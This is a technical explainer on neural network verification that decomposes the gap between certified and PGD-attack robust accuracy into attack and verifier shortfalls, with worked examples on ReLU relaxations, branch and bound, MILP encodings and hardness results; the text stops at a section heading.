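# The gap between certified and empirical robust accuracy as a measure of what neural network verifiers miss

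## Certified accuracy, attack accuracy and the inputs between them

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a neural network classifies correctly and continues to classify correctly after any small change within a stated limit. The concept comes largely from work on image classifiers, which can switch to a wrong answer after changes to a picture that a person would barely notice. Researchers call a picture altered in this way an adversarial example. For most networks nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly, so researchers estimate it in two ways. One is to run an attack, a program that searches for adversarial examples. The share of correctly classified inputs for which it finds none is the attack accuracy, or empirical robust accuracy, which can be too high but never too low. The other is to run a verifier, a program that searches for a mathematical proof that no adversarial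 example exists. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs with such a proof, and it can only underestimate robust accuracy.

Certified accuracy and attack accuracy are rarely equal. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, calls the gap between certified and empirical robustness "ever-present". The gap includes both robust inputs that the verifier fails to certify and non-robust inputs that the attack fails to break, so its size does not measure the verifier's misses alone.

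### What counts as a small change

A classifier turns an input into one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. Local robustness is a property of the classifier at a single input. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, state it for an input x₀ with correct label y₀ and a radius ε. The network f is robust at x₀ if

argmaxⱼ f(x′)ⱼ = y₀ for every x′ with ‖x′ − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε.

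The double bars with the infinity sign denote the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change in any one coordinate. In a picture, a coordinate is the brightness of one pixel in one colour channel. The limit applies to each coordinate separately, so an attacker may alter every pixel at once, as *Feature Squeezing* (2017) points out, provided no value changes by more than ε.

A common choice is ε = 2/255. Image files usually store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, and networks usually receive these numbers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A radius of 2/255 lets each value move up to two steps up or down, so a pixel at 120 may end anywhere from 118 to 122. Some papers keep the original scale and write the same radius as ε = 2. The changes are hard to see, but there are far too many to test one by one. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32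 pixels and three channels, or 3,072 values. With five whole-number options for each value, the number of allowed images has more than 2,100 digits (somewhat fewer if many pixels are close to pure black or white).

### What an attack can establish

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the usual yardstick. PGD works on the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. It starts from the original image or from a random point within the radius, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, and moves each value by a fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss. Any value that has strayed more than ε from the original goes back to the limit. In symbols, with δ for the current change to the image,

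δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L(f(x₀ + δ), y₀)), −ε, +ε).

The attack repeats this for a set number of steps, often from several random starts. If the network misclassifies any image along the way, that image proves the attack succeeded, and anyone can check by feeding it to the network. Undefended networks tend to fail quickly. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of three steps before misclassification for an ordinary classifier of ImageNet photographs at ε = 4/255.

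An attack's failure to find an adversarial example does not prove that none exists. Doldo and colleagues found that some images take thousands of steps to attack successfully, and that PGD with a fixed step size often falls into a loop, returning to a point it has already visited. A run caught in a loop will never succeed, but the loop covers only a handful of points in the allowed region. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses, which is fair evidence that gradient-based search missed little on those images. They conceded that isolated points with far higher loss might still exist.

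On other networks, the search misses many adversarial inputs. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, describe one cause in ordinarily trained networks. When a network is very confident, its loss is so close to zero that the computed gradient gives PGD no usable direction. They also trained a CIFAR-10 network with an unusually strong penalty on large weights. Its accuracy was 7.11% against a five-step PGD attack and below 0.1% against a 100-step attack, both limited by Euclidean distance instead of ℓ∞.

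### What a verifier can establish

A verifier checks the margin for each wrong class, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of the wrong one. The network is robust at x₀ if every margin stays positive throughout the allowed region. Computing the smallest margin exactly is an NP-complete problem, and the worst-case effort grows very quickly with the size of the network, so many verifiers compute a lower bound on the margin instead. A positive bound for every wrong class proves that the network is robust at x₀. A negative bound is inconclusive, because the margin may be negative or the bound may be loose.

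In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and Adibi (2026) ran a looser and a tighter version of the same verifier on one handwritten 8. The looser version ruled out eight of the nine wrong digits but could not rule out a 2, because its bound was on the wrong side of zero by 0.0355. The tighter version ruled out all nine, which showed that the image was robust even though the looser version had failed to verify it.

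A verifier can thus return a proof of robustness, a counterexample (an adversarial example it has found), or "unknown". Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if every input it reports as robust is robust, and complete if it reports every robust input as robust. By these definitions, an attack that reports "robust" whenever it finds no counterexample is complete, because a robust input has no counterexample to find, but it is not sound.

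In practice, a verifier is called "complete" if it settles every case given enough time, usually by splitting a hard problem into easier ones. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown" however long it runs. The distinction matters less in published evaluations because they all have to stop at some point, and a complete verifier under a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, as Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) observe in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*.

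Soundness needs two qualifications. First, Szász and colleagues stress that the proofs concern the network as an exact mathematical function, whereas a computer runs it with rounding errors, and they built networks that behave differently in the two cases. Second, some certificates rest on random sampling, most famously those from randomised smoothing. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, class these methods as probabilistic: they may certify a non-robust input, though only with a small probability fixed in advance. The discussion below covers only deterministic verifiers, which are not allowed this error, so its bounds hold without a margin for it.

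### Two bounds and two shortfalls

Let C be the certified accuracy, A the attack accuracy and R the true robust accuracy, each as a share of the same test set. All three count only inputs that the network classifies correctly to begin with. If the verifier is sound, every input with a proof is robust, so C cannot exceed R. And every robust input survives every attack, since there is nothing within the radius for the attack to find, so R cannot exceed A. Hence

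C ≤ R ≤ A.

Subtracting C from A and inserting R in the middle gives

A − C = (A − R) + (R − C).

The left-hand side is the gap. The term A − R is the share of inputs that have an adversarial example the attack failed to find. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) named this quantity "obscurity" and showed that it can be large. One published defence for ImageNet classifiers had 75% accuracy under its original evaluation and 0% under a stronger attack. The term R − C is the share of inputs that are robust but lack a proof, and only this term measures the incompleteness of the verifier. Neither term can be negative, so a narrow gap means that the attack and the verifier both missed few inputs, whereas a wide gap could come from either.

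The same term can refer to different quantities in different papers. Tjeng and colleagues use "adversarial accuracy" for R, while Lee and Chandrakasan use it for A. Maleki and Adibi apply "empirical robust accuracy", the usual name for A, to the certified share C.

### An example with 1,000 images

Suppose a researcher runs PGD and then an incomplete verifier on the same 1,000 test images, with these results.

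| Outcome | Images | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Network wrong on the unaltered image | 200 | Not robust |
| PGD finds an adversarial example | 250 | Not robust |
| Verifier finds a proof | 450 | Robust |
| Neither | 100 | Undecided |

The certified accuracy C is 450 out of 1,000, or 45%. The attack accuracy A is 55% because it also includes the undecided images, since PGD found no adversarial example for them. The true value R is somewhere from 45% to 55%, and these results can't narrow that range.

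If all 100 undecided images are robust, R is 55%, the attack found every non-robust image, and the verifier accounts for the whole 10-point gap. If none are robust, R is 45%, and no verifier could have proved any more images robust. If 70 are robust, the verifier accounts for 7 points and the attack for 3. The researcher would report the same C and A in all three cases.

The figures also depend on the choice of denominator. Bosman, Berger and colleagues note in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* that some authors exclude images that the network misclassifies even without perturbation. Excluding them here would change the figures to 56.25% and 68.75% and widen the gap to 12.5 points, even though both tools' outputs would be the same.

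The gap also depends on the choice of radius. Bosman and colleagues work with a critical ε for each input, the largest radius at which the network is still robust there. A verifier can typically prove robustness only up to some smaller radius, and an attack typically succeeds only from some larger one. If those two radii are 1.5/255 and 3/255 for a given image, the image is certified at 1/255, undecided at 2/255 and successfully attacked at 4/255. The gap at a given radius depends on how many images are undecided there. It is zero at ε = 0, where certified and attack accuracy both equal ordinary accuracy, and it returns to zero once ε is large enough for the attack to succeed on every image. Comparing one verifier's gap of 10 points at one radius with another's gap of 5 at a different radius therefore does not show which verifier is better.

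### When the undecided share and the gap part company

In the example, the undecided share (100 of 1,000 images) equals A − C exactly because two conditions hold. The first is that both tools ran on the same images. If PGD had run on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and the verifier on a random 1,000 of them, chance alone could have shifted C by a point or two relative to A, and the gap would have included that noise.

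The other condition is that the verifier contributed no counterexamples of its own. Complete verifiers often do. Suppose a complete verifier takes over the 100 undecided images and finds adversarial examples for 40 of them, leaving 60 open when time runs out. The undecided share drops to 6%. The accuracy under PGD is still 55% and C is still 45%, so the gap remains 10 points. With K for the share of images on which the verifier finds a counterexample that the attack missed,

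undecided share = (A − C) − K.

The 40 counterexamples narrow the range for R to 45–51%. At least 4 points of the gap therefore come from adversarial examples the attack missed, and at most 6 from robust inputs the verifier failed to certify. In general, A − R is at least K, and R − C is at most the undecided share.

Tjeng and colleagues published a case in which most of the gap came from adversarial examples that the attack had missed. Their verifier encodes the network exactly as an optimisation problem with whole-number variables, and they stopped it after 1,200 seconds per image. On one CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, accuracy under PGD was 51.77%. The verifier found counterexamples for every image that PGD had broken and for some others, which lowered the upper bound on R to 50.16%, and its proofs gave a C of 49.80%. Of the 1.97-point gap between PGD and the proofs, only 0.36 points remained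 undecided. At least 1.61 points, more than four fifths of the gap, came from images whose adversarial examples PGD had missed. Attributing the whole gap to the verifier would overstate its shortfall at least fivefold.

Readers therefore need to know which A a paper reports. If A takes the verifier's counterexamples into account, the gap again equals the undecided share. If A comes from PGD alone, the gap exceeds the undecided share whenever the verifier has found a counterexample for an input that PGD failed to break.

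### Why researchers use the gap anyway

R − C would be the better measure of a verifier, but calculating it requires R. Maleki and Adibi point out that the robust inputs an incomplete verifier fails to prove are unobservable, since identifying them would require the missing proof. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that existing benchmarks typically lack a known correct answer for the hard instances. Complete verification could in principle supply the answers, but Kaulen and colleagues note that it often cannot resolve difficult cases with a reasonable amount of computation. C and A, by contrast, can be calculated for any network on which the verifier and the attack will run.

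Comparing the two accuracies can also reveal some errors. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) compares certified accuracy with accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks, and treats the consistently higher AutoAttack accuracy as a sign that the certificates are correct. An attack accuracy below the certified accuracy on the same images would expose a fault. A higher attack accuracy is weaker evidence that the certificates are correct, because the totals don't show whether the verifier certified images that the attack broke. In the example above, if the verifier had issued false proofs for 20 of the 250 images that PGD broke, C would have risen only to 47%, still well under A. Comparing the two tools' results image by image would reveal all 20 false proofs.

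## Why a sound verifier can fail on a robust input

A robust input adds to R − C when the verifier's lower bound on its margin is too loose to be positive. The looseness enters at the network's non-linear units. In most of the networks in this literature, that unit is the ReLU (rectified linear unit). It receives a number v, which is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, and outputs

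ReLU(v) = max(0, v).

A ReLU is on when its input is positive and off when its input is negative. For a given image and radius, many ReLUs stay on, or stay off, under every allowed perturbation. Each of these acts as a linear function over those perturbations, so it causes no difficulty. The remaining ReLUs are called unstable because their input can be negative or positive, depending on the perturbation. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) put them in a separate category in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*.

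A network small enough to check by hand shows what goes wrong. It has one input x, which may lie anywhere from −1 to 1, and its margin over the only wrong class is

m(x) = 0.1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5).

Here p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(x − 0.5), and both ReLUs are unstable. When x is negative, p and q are both 0 and the margin is 0.1. As x goes from 0 to 0.5, only p grows, and the margin rises to 0.6. Beyond 0.5, p and q grow at the same rate, so the margin stays at 0.6. The minimum margin is 0.1, so the network is robust.

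### Interval bounds

The cheapest method, interval bound propagation, stores only a lowest and a highest possible value for each unit. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give the formulas. Suppose a layer computes Wz + b from inputs z that lie between l and u. With the centre μ = (l + u)/2 and the half-width r = (u − l)/2, the outputs have

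centre μ′ = Wμ + b and half-width r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is the weight matrix without its minus signs. The new bounds are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. A ReLU never decreases when its input rises, so applying it to both bounds gives the bounds on its output. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

In the example, x has centre 0 and half-width 1, so x − 0.5 has centre −0.5 and half-width 1 and runs from −1.5 to 0.5. Hence p lies between 0 and 1, and q between 0 and 0.5. The lowest margin these ranges allow is

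0.1 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.4.

No input produces that combination, because p = 0 requires x to be at most 0 and q = 0.5 requires x to be 1. The proof fails only because interval arithmetic does not track that p and q depend on the same x.

Gowal and colleagues avoid this loss at the last layer by subtracting the class scores before computing bounds. If the correct class scores h + 0.1 and the wrong class scores h, with h anywhere from 0 to 1, bounding the scores separately gives a lower bound of 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 on the margin. Subtracting first cancels h and gives 0.1. This works because the last layer is linear, but it doesn't reduce the loss at earlier ReLUs.

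### The triangle relaxation

A tighter method keeps the relation between each ReLU's input and its output. For an unstable ReLU whose input v lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the output y satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ v and y ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l).

These inequalities describe a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Salman, Yang and colleagues point out in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that this triangle is the best convex relaxation of a single ReLU considered alone. All the constraints are linear, so a standard linear-programming solver can find the smallest margin they allow. The slack is greatest at v = 0, where the true output is 0 but the triangle extends up to −lu/(u − l). This maximum slack vanishes as l or u approaches 0, and for an interval of given width it is largest when l = −u.

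For q in the example, l = −1.5 and u = 0.5, so the upper constraint is q ≤ 0.25(x + 1). For p, the lower constraints are p ≥ 0 and p ≥ x. Together they give

m(x) ≥ 0.1 + max(0, x) − 0.25(x + 1),

and the right-hand side reaches its minimum, −0.15, at x = 0. The triangle allows q to be 0.25 there, although the real q is 0. The bound has improved from −0.4 to −0.15 and still proves nothing.

Solving linear programs for every unit is slow, so many verifiers replace the two lower constraints with a single line y ≥ λv. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes this for DeepPoly and CROWN, which are mathematically identical and typically set λ to 0 or 1. Any λ from 0 to 1 is sound, but the choice affects the bound. In the example, setting λ for p to 0 gives a bound of −0.4, setting it to 1 gives −0.9, and setting it to 0.25 gives −0.15,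 which matches the full triangle.

### Branch and bound

Splitting the problem into cases removes the slack. A verifier that uses branch and bound first bounds the margin over the whole region. If the bound is not positive, the verifier picks an unstable ReLU, splits the perturbations into those with v ≤ 0 and those with v ≥ 0, and bounds the margin in each case. It keeps splitting until every case has a positive bound, it finds a counterexample, or it runs out of time. The table gives the cases for the two-ReLU network.

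| Range of x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 0.5) | Interval bound | Triangle bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | unstable | unstable | −0.4 | −0.15 |
| −1 to 0 | off | off | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0 to 1 | on | unstable | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | on | off | 0.1 | not needed |
| 0.5 to 1 | on | on | 0.1 | not needed |

With the triangle relaxation, one split on the sign of x is enough. For negative x, the margin is exactly 0.1. For positive x, p equals x and the new triangle gives q ≤ 0.5x, so the margin is at least 0.1 + 0.5x. The margin is therefore at least 0.1 in both cases, which proves robustness even though q is still unstable for positive x. Interval bounds need a further split at x = 0.5.

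Once a case has no unstable ReLUs left, the network is linear within that case and the triangle method is exact. Branch and bound therefore eventually settles every input, but the looseness of the relaxation can make it very slow. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) note in *Reluplex* that a network with n ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ cases. Only unstable ReLUs need splitting, but 20 of them already allow about a million cases and 30 about a billion. At a millisecond per case, checking them all would take about 17 minutes for 20 unstable ReLUs and 12 days for 30.

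Many of these cases never arise. In the example, ReLU(x) cannot be off while ReLU(x − 0.5) is on. In experiments on aircraft collision avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, Katz and colleagues found that their search could ignore many of the ReLUs.

Exponential growth in the number of cases can still be unavoidable for a given relaxation, even when the property is obvious. For example, a network could have k separate inputs, each between −1 and 1, and a margin of 0.1 plus the sum of ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(xᵢ − 0.5) over all of them. No term can be negative, so the smallest margin is again 0.1, but the triangle bound is 0.1 − 0.25k. Splitting on the sign of one xᵢ raises the bound by 0.25, so the bound stays negative until the verifier has fixed all k signs. For k = 20, this takes 1,048,576 cases. Splitting each input at 0.5 instead takes 2,745, because every term with xᵢ above 0.5 adds 0.5 to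 the margin, which offsets the slack of two other terms. The number of cases still grows exponentially, but by a factor of about 1.47 per input instead of 2. Two complete verifiers with the same relaxation and time limit can thus leave different inputs undecided just because they choose different splits.

### How hard the problem is in the worst case

Katz and colleagues proved that there are limits to what a better algorithm can achieve. They showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies one list of linear constraints and produces an output that satisfies another. Checking local robustness is a problem of this form. The input constraints describe the allowed box, and the output constraint requires a wrong class to score at least as high as the correct one.

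Membership in NP is easy, since anyone can check a proposed input by running the network on it. For hardness, Katz and colleagues translate 3-SAT into a network. 3-SAT is the standard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations by "or". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a clause over a, b and c becomes

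1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c)),

which is 1 if at least one of them is true and 0 otherwise. A negated variable enters as 1 − a. The network adds up its n clauses, and the output constraint requires the sum to be n.

Because the inputs are continuous, the construction must also restrict each x to 0 or 1. The paper does this with the sum ReLU(t − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + t) for a small t. The constraint printed in the paper also allows x = 0.5, but the theorem still holds because requiring the sum to equal t leaves only 0 and 1.

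If P ≠ NP, as almost all computer scientists believe, any sound verifier that always finishes in polynomial time fails to certify a robust input on some network. This result does not identify the network. A network that encodes a logic puzzle may be much harder to verify than one that classifies photographs.

Let r₀ be the size of the smallest change that alters the network's answer, and r the radius that a verifier certifies. Weng and colleagues proved that even approximating r₀ is hard: unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio r₀/r within (1 − o(1)) ln n for networks with n neurons, where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2. Under a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, even a running time of 2 to the power o(nᶜ), for a fixed c between 0 and 1, is too short.

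The result covers only perturbations measured in the ℓ₁ norm, which adds up the changes to all coordinates, and not the ℓ∞ norm used for most of the figures in this literature. It also doesn't describe typical behaviour. On small networks, Weng and colleagues' own fast algorithms came within a factor of two to three of the exact radius.

### Networks that would make a cheap bound exact

These hardness theorems assume that the verifier must handle any network. Training offers some choice of network, so other researchers have asked whether a network could compute the desired function and also make an easily computed bound exact.

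*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) demonstrates a limit of interval analysis with only three data points: −2 and 2 in the negative class and 0 in the positive class. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier can be robust at each point for every radius below 1, and simple networks achieve this. The paper proves that no feed-forward ReLU network allows interval analysis to verify this robustness for all those radii.

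A network that is robust at all these radii must output exactly 0 at the boundaries x = −1 and x = 1. If a ReLU network has the same output at two points, its interval bounds on some interval strictly between them include that output. Here the bounds include 0 on an interval around the middle point at some radius below 1, so the proof fails there.

The result depends heavily on the condition "for every radius below 1." Baader and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that every continuous function on a bounded region has a ReLU network whose interval bounds are correct to within any chosen error. So at a radius of 0.99, there is a network that intervals can prove robust, though it may be large.

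Networks with one hidden layer face a stronger restriction. Mirman and colleagues place points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels −1 and 1 that the network must output exactly at those points. For any positive α up to 1, interval analysis cannot prove that such a network is robust at radius α on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more of these points. At α = 0.5, that means nine or more points. Yet a network with one hidden layer can be robust on all nine, so R would be 100% but C would be lower.

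Mirman and colleagues present their results as an explanation for the gap between certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, then about 60%, and ordinary accuracy of over 95%. Their theorems prove less than this, because the three-point result rules out proofs only at radii close to half the distance between points, and the other result concerns networks far shallower than those in use.

Baader and colleagues extended the question to tighter relaxations. They call a relaxation precise for a network if its bounds equal the true minimum and maximum on every box of inputs. For functions of one variable with finitely many straight pieces, they proved that:

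- intervals can be precise for every function that only rises or only falls, though not for every convex function;
- DeepPoly and the triangle can be precise for both kinds;
- relaxing all the ReLUs of a layer jointly can be precise for every such function.

With two variables, relaxations that treat each ReLU separately cannot bound even max(x, y) exactly. The obvious network computes y + ReLU(x − y). When both inputs range from 0 to 1, the true maximum is 1, but at x = y = 1 the triangle relaxation allows the ReLU to output 0.5 instead of 0, so the upper bound is 1.5. Baader and colleagues showed that no other finite ReLU network avoids the problem. Near some point on the diagonal x = y, every ReLU in the network either switches exactly on the diagonal or does not switch at all, and the triangle relaxation's bounds there are no tighter than those for a network with a single ReLU(x − y).

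However, a verifier can certify an image without being precise on every box. It only needs a positive bound on one box, and a loose bound can still be positive.

### Relaxing several ReLUs together

The two-ReLU example has a short proof that doesn't split into cases. Since x is larger than x − 0.5, p is never smaller than q. A relaxation that covers both ReLUs jointly can include the constraint p − q ≥ 0, which makes the bound 0.1. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) builds convolutional networks from many such pairs, ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c) with b > c. These networks are robust by construction, but a verifier that relaxes the two ReLUs separately can compute negative bounds for them.

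Joint relaxations also have limits. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) studied the tightest convex relaxation that handles one layer at a time, however many neurons the layer has. They proved that for any convex polytope of inputs (other than a single point) and any number T, there is a ReLU network for which the relaxation's lower bound on the output is at least T below the true minimum.

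Their construction is short. As x runs from −1 to 1, the pair (ReLU(x + 1), ReLU(x)) traces a bent line from (0, 0) through (1, 0) to (2, 1). A convex set that contains the line must also contain the straight segment between its ends, including the point (1, 0.5). The rest of the network computes

2T|u₁ − 1| + 2T|u₂ − 0.5|,

with u₁ and u₂ for the two coordinates. This is at least T everywhere on the bent line but 0 at (1, 0.5), so the bound is at most 0 while the true minimum is T.

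T by itself is not very informative, because larger weights can inflate any error. Mao and colleagues also proved that the computed range can be wider than the true range by an arbitrarily large factor. Handling several layers together does not remove the problem if the relaxation covers at most a fixed fraction (below 1) of the layers at a time, because inserting enough layers that merely copy their input separates the two halves of the construction again. A 2026 revision of the paper comes with formal proofs of all these results in the proof checker Lean.

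Mao and colleagues also proved that, for every ReLU network and every convex polytope of inputs, another network computes the same outputs on that polytope and has exact bounds under the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation. Their proof appends a clipping step of the form m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − n), where m and n are the true minimum and maximum of the output y. The two-ReLU example is such a step, clipping x + 0.1 to the range from 0.1 to 0.6. The construction has no direct practical use because it requires the bounds that a verifier is meant to compute.

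Joint relaxation can also reduce the number of cases that branch and bound must check. On a network that computes the maximum of d inputs, Mao and colleagues count 2ᵈ⁻¹ cases with separate relaxations and one with the joint relaxation. But they require exact bounds, and they count a case as closed with separate relaxations only when no unstable ReLU remains. A practical verifier can stop as soon as the bound is positive, as in the two-ReLU example, so joint relaxation may save it fewer cases.

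### Why the size of the gap depends on the network

None of these theorems gives the value of R − C for a particular trained network, because R and C depend on the trained weights and the test images, and the theorems involve neither. They establish that a bad network exists, or that no network is good in every respect. A relaxation whose error can be arbitrarily large in theory might certify all or none of the robust images in a given test set.

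Even complete knowledge of the function that a network computes would not settle the matter. Baader and colleagues give a way to write a rising step that suits intervals, and with it the margin from the example becomes

m(x) = 0.6 − ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x)).

This equals the original margin for every x. Interval analysis now puts ReLU(x) between 0 and 1, the input of the outer ReLU between −0.5 and 0.5, its output between 0 and 0.5, and the margin between 0.1 and 0.6, which are the margin's exact minimum and maximum. The two networks give the same answer on every input, so they have the same R, and no attack can succeed on either. The interval verifier certifies this network but not the original because their weights express the same function differently.

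Training affects the weights in this way. Gowal and colleagues report that interval bounds are often loose on arbitrary networks but become tight on networks trained to tighten them, which is called certified training. Mirman and colleagues write that on ordinarily trained networks, incomplete methods can verify only a small percentage of the images that resist attack. Training also affects the speed of complete verifiers. According to Salman and colleagues, the exact method of Tjeng and colleagues is fast on networks trained with a linear relaxation in the loss and much slower on normally trained ones. Under the same time limit, the same verifier therefore leaves more inputs undecided on the normally trained networks.

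## Small networks where the true robust accuracy is known

On a small enough network, a complete verifier can decide whether each test image has an adversarial example, which gives the true robust accuracy, R. The gap then splits into the attack's shortfall, A − R, and the verifier's shortfall, R − C. These results can test the common assumption that PGD finds almost every adversarial example and the verifier therefore accounts for almost the whole gap. Most of the figures date from 2017 to 2020. A network's R does not change, but both shortfalls reflect the attacks and verifiers of the time.

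### Encoding the network exactly

Tjeng and colleagues used mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which is optimisation under linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable ReLU gets one such variable, a, which is 0 when the ReLU is off and 1 when it is on. If the ReLU's input v lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output y must satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ v, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ v − l(1 − a), a ∈ {0, 1}.

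The constraints encode the ReLU exactly. When a = 0, y ≤ u·a and y ≥ 0 give y = 0, and y ≥ v then gives v ≤ 0. When a = 1, y ≤ v − l(1 − a) becomes y ≤ v, which together with y ≥ v gives y = v, and y ≥ 0 then gives v ≥ 0.

If a could also take values between 0 and 1, the same constraints would describe the triangle relaxation. In the earlier two-ReLU example, setting a to 0.5 would allow the false output of 0.25 that made the triangle's bound fail, but restricting a to 0 or 1 rules out that output.

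To check an image, the verifier adds the limits on each pixel and the condition that some wrong class scores higher than the correct one. Any solution is an adversarial example, and if none exists, the network is robust at that image. The solver searches by branch and bound on the values of *a*, solving a linear program at each step.

The running time depends mainly on how many ReLUs are unstable. Before the search, the verifier bounds each ReLU's input with interval arithmetic, and it uses slower linear programs only where the intervals don't determine the input's sign. One convolutional network with certified training for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 4,804 ReLUs. At ε = 0.1, about 121 of them were unstable on an average image, and verification took 3.5 seconds. A network with the same architecture, trained on PGD's adversarial examples, had 546 unstable ReLUs and took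 136 seconds.

The values of l and u also affect the running time. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced them with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, the average time on the first network rose from 3.5 to about 4,600 seconds. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2019) gives an even tighter encoding that still needs only one whole-number variable per ReLU, but it requires exponentially many constraints.

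### The gap split into its two parts

Tjeng and colleagues allowed the solver 1,200 seconds per image, and it settled all 10,000 MNIST test images for five combinations of network and radius. In the table, R comes from the solver, A from PGD, and C from the best verifier previously applied to each network. All figures are percentages of the test set.

| Training | ε | A | R | Earlier C | Attack's part | Verifier's part |
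|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 0.1 | 95.89 | 95.62 | 94.18 | 0.27 | 1.44 |
| PGD | 0.1 | 90.97 | 90.26 | 84.59 | 0.71 | 5.67 |
| Certified | 0.2 | 90.46 | 89.32 | 82.50 | 1.14 | 6.82 |
| Certified | 0.3 | 77.30 | 74.21 | 64.97 | 3.09 | 9.24 |
| Certified | 0.4 | 60.78 | 51.02 | 37.51 | 9.76 | 13.51 |

The top row shows the first exact robust accuracy computed for an MNIST classifier under ℓ∞ perturbations. The solver proved robustness for 95.62% of the images and found a misclassified input for the other 4.38%, or 438 images. The network misclassified 189 of these without any perturbation. PGD found adversarial examples for 222 of the remaining 249 and missed 27.

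At ε = 0.4, PGD missed 976 of 2,285. The attack's share of the gap rises from 11–16% in the first three rows to 25% at ε = 0.3 and 42% at ε = 0.4. Each row is a different network, and the networks tested at larger radii were also trained for larger perturbations, so the radius may not be the only cause of the increase.

If the MILP solver replaces the earlier verifier, C equals R in every row. The gap at ε = 0.4 is then 9.76 points, even though the solver certifies every robust input.

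Tjeng and colleagues also examined which adversarial examples PGD misses. They grouped images by the distance to the nearest adversarial example and ran PGD from a single random start. PGD nearly always succeeded when that distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached ε. Their explanation is that when the nearest adversarial example is closer, the gradient usually leads to an adversarial example from more starting points. More restarts would presumably have found some of the missed examples. The pattern also suggests that someone could deliberately hide adversarial examples from PGD by training a network to have them only near the edge of the allowed region.

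### Where the solver ran out of time

In the other six cases, some images were still undecided after 1,200 seconds, but often too few to matter. On a larger certified-trained MNIST network, with 48,064 ReLUs, the solver left only 0.07% of images undecided at ε = 0.3. The gap between PGD and the earlier verifier was 22.28 points, of which PGD accounted for 4.42 to 4.49. On a certified-trained CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs, tested at ε = 8/255, the gap was only 2.00 points. PGD accounted for 0.77 to 1.08 of those, so it and the earlier verifier contributed about equally.

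The hardest network to verify was one of the smallest, with a single hidden layer of 500 ReLUs. It had been trained with a bound from semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation more general than linear programming. About 298 of its ReLUs were unstable on an average image, and the solver left 16.45% of the test set undecided at ε = 0.1. The incomplete verifier that the network was trained for certified fewer images overall (65.23% against the solver's 69.19%), but it certified 372 images on which the solver had timed out. Combining the two sets of proofs raises C to 72.91% and cuts the undecided share to 12.73%.

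Many of those undecided images may well be robust. When Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of first-layer weights and the smallest 25% of second-layer weights to zero, ordinary accuracy barely changed, but the undecided share fell to 3.23%. The pruned network's R was between 81.74% and 84.97%. This suggests that the original network's R is well above 72.91%, but doesn't establish it, because the two networks compute different functions.

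The choice of solver software can also create a gap. On the certified-trained network in the table's first row, the commercial solver Gurobi decided every image. With the same encoding, the free solver GLPK certified only 92.70% and left 3.80% undecided. PGD accuracy is 3.19 points higher than GLPK's certified accuracy C. Since the true robust accuracy R is 95.62%, 2.92 of those points come from GLPK's timeouts and none from a loose encoding.

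### How much the best layer-wise relaxation recovers

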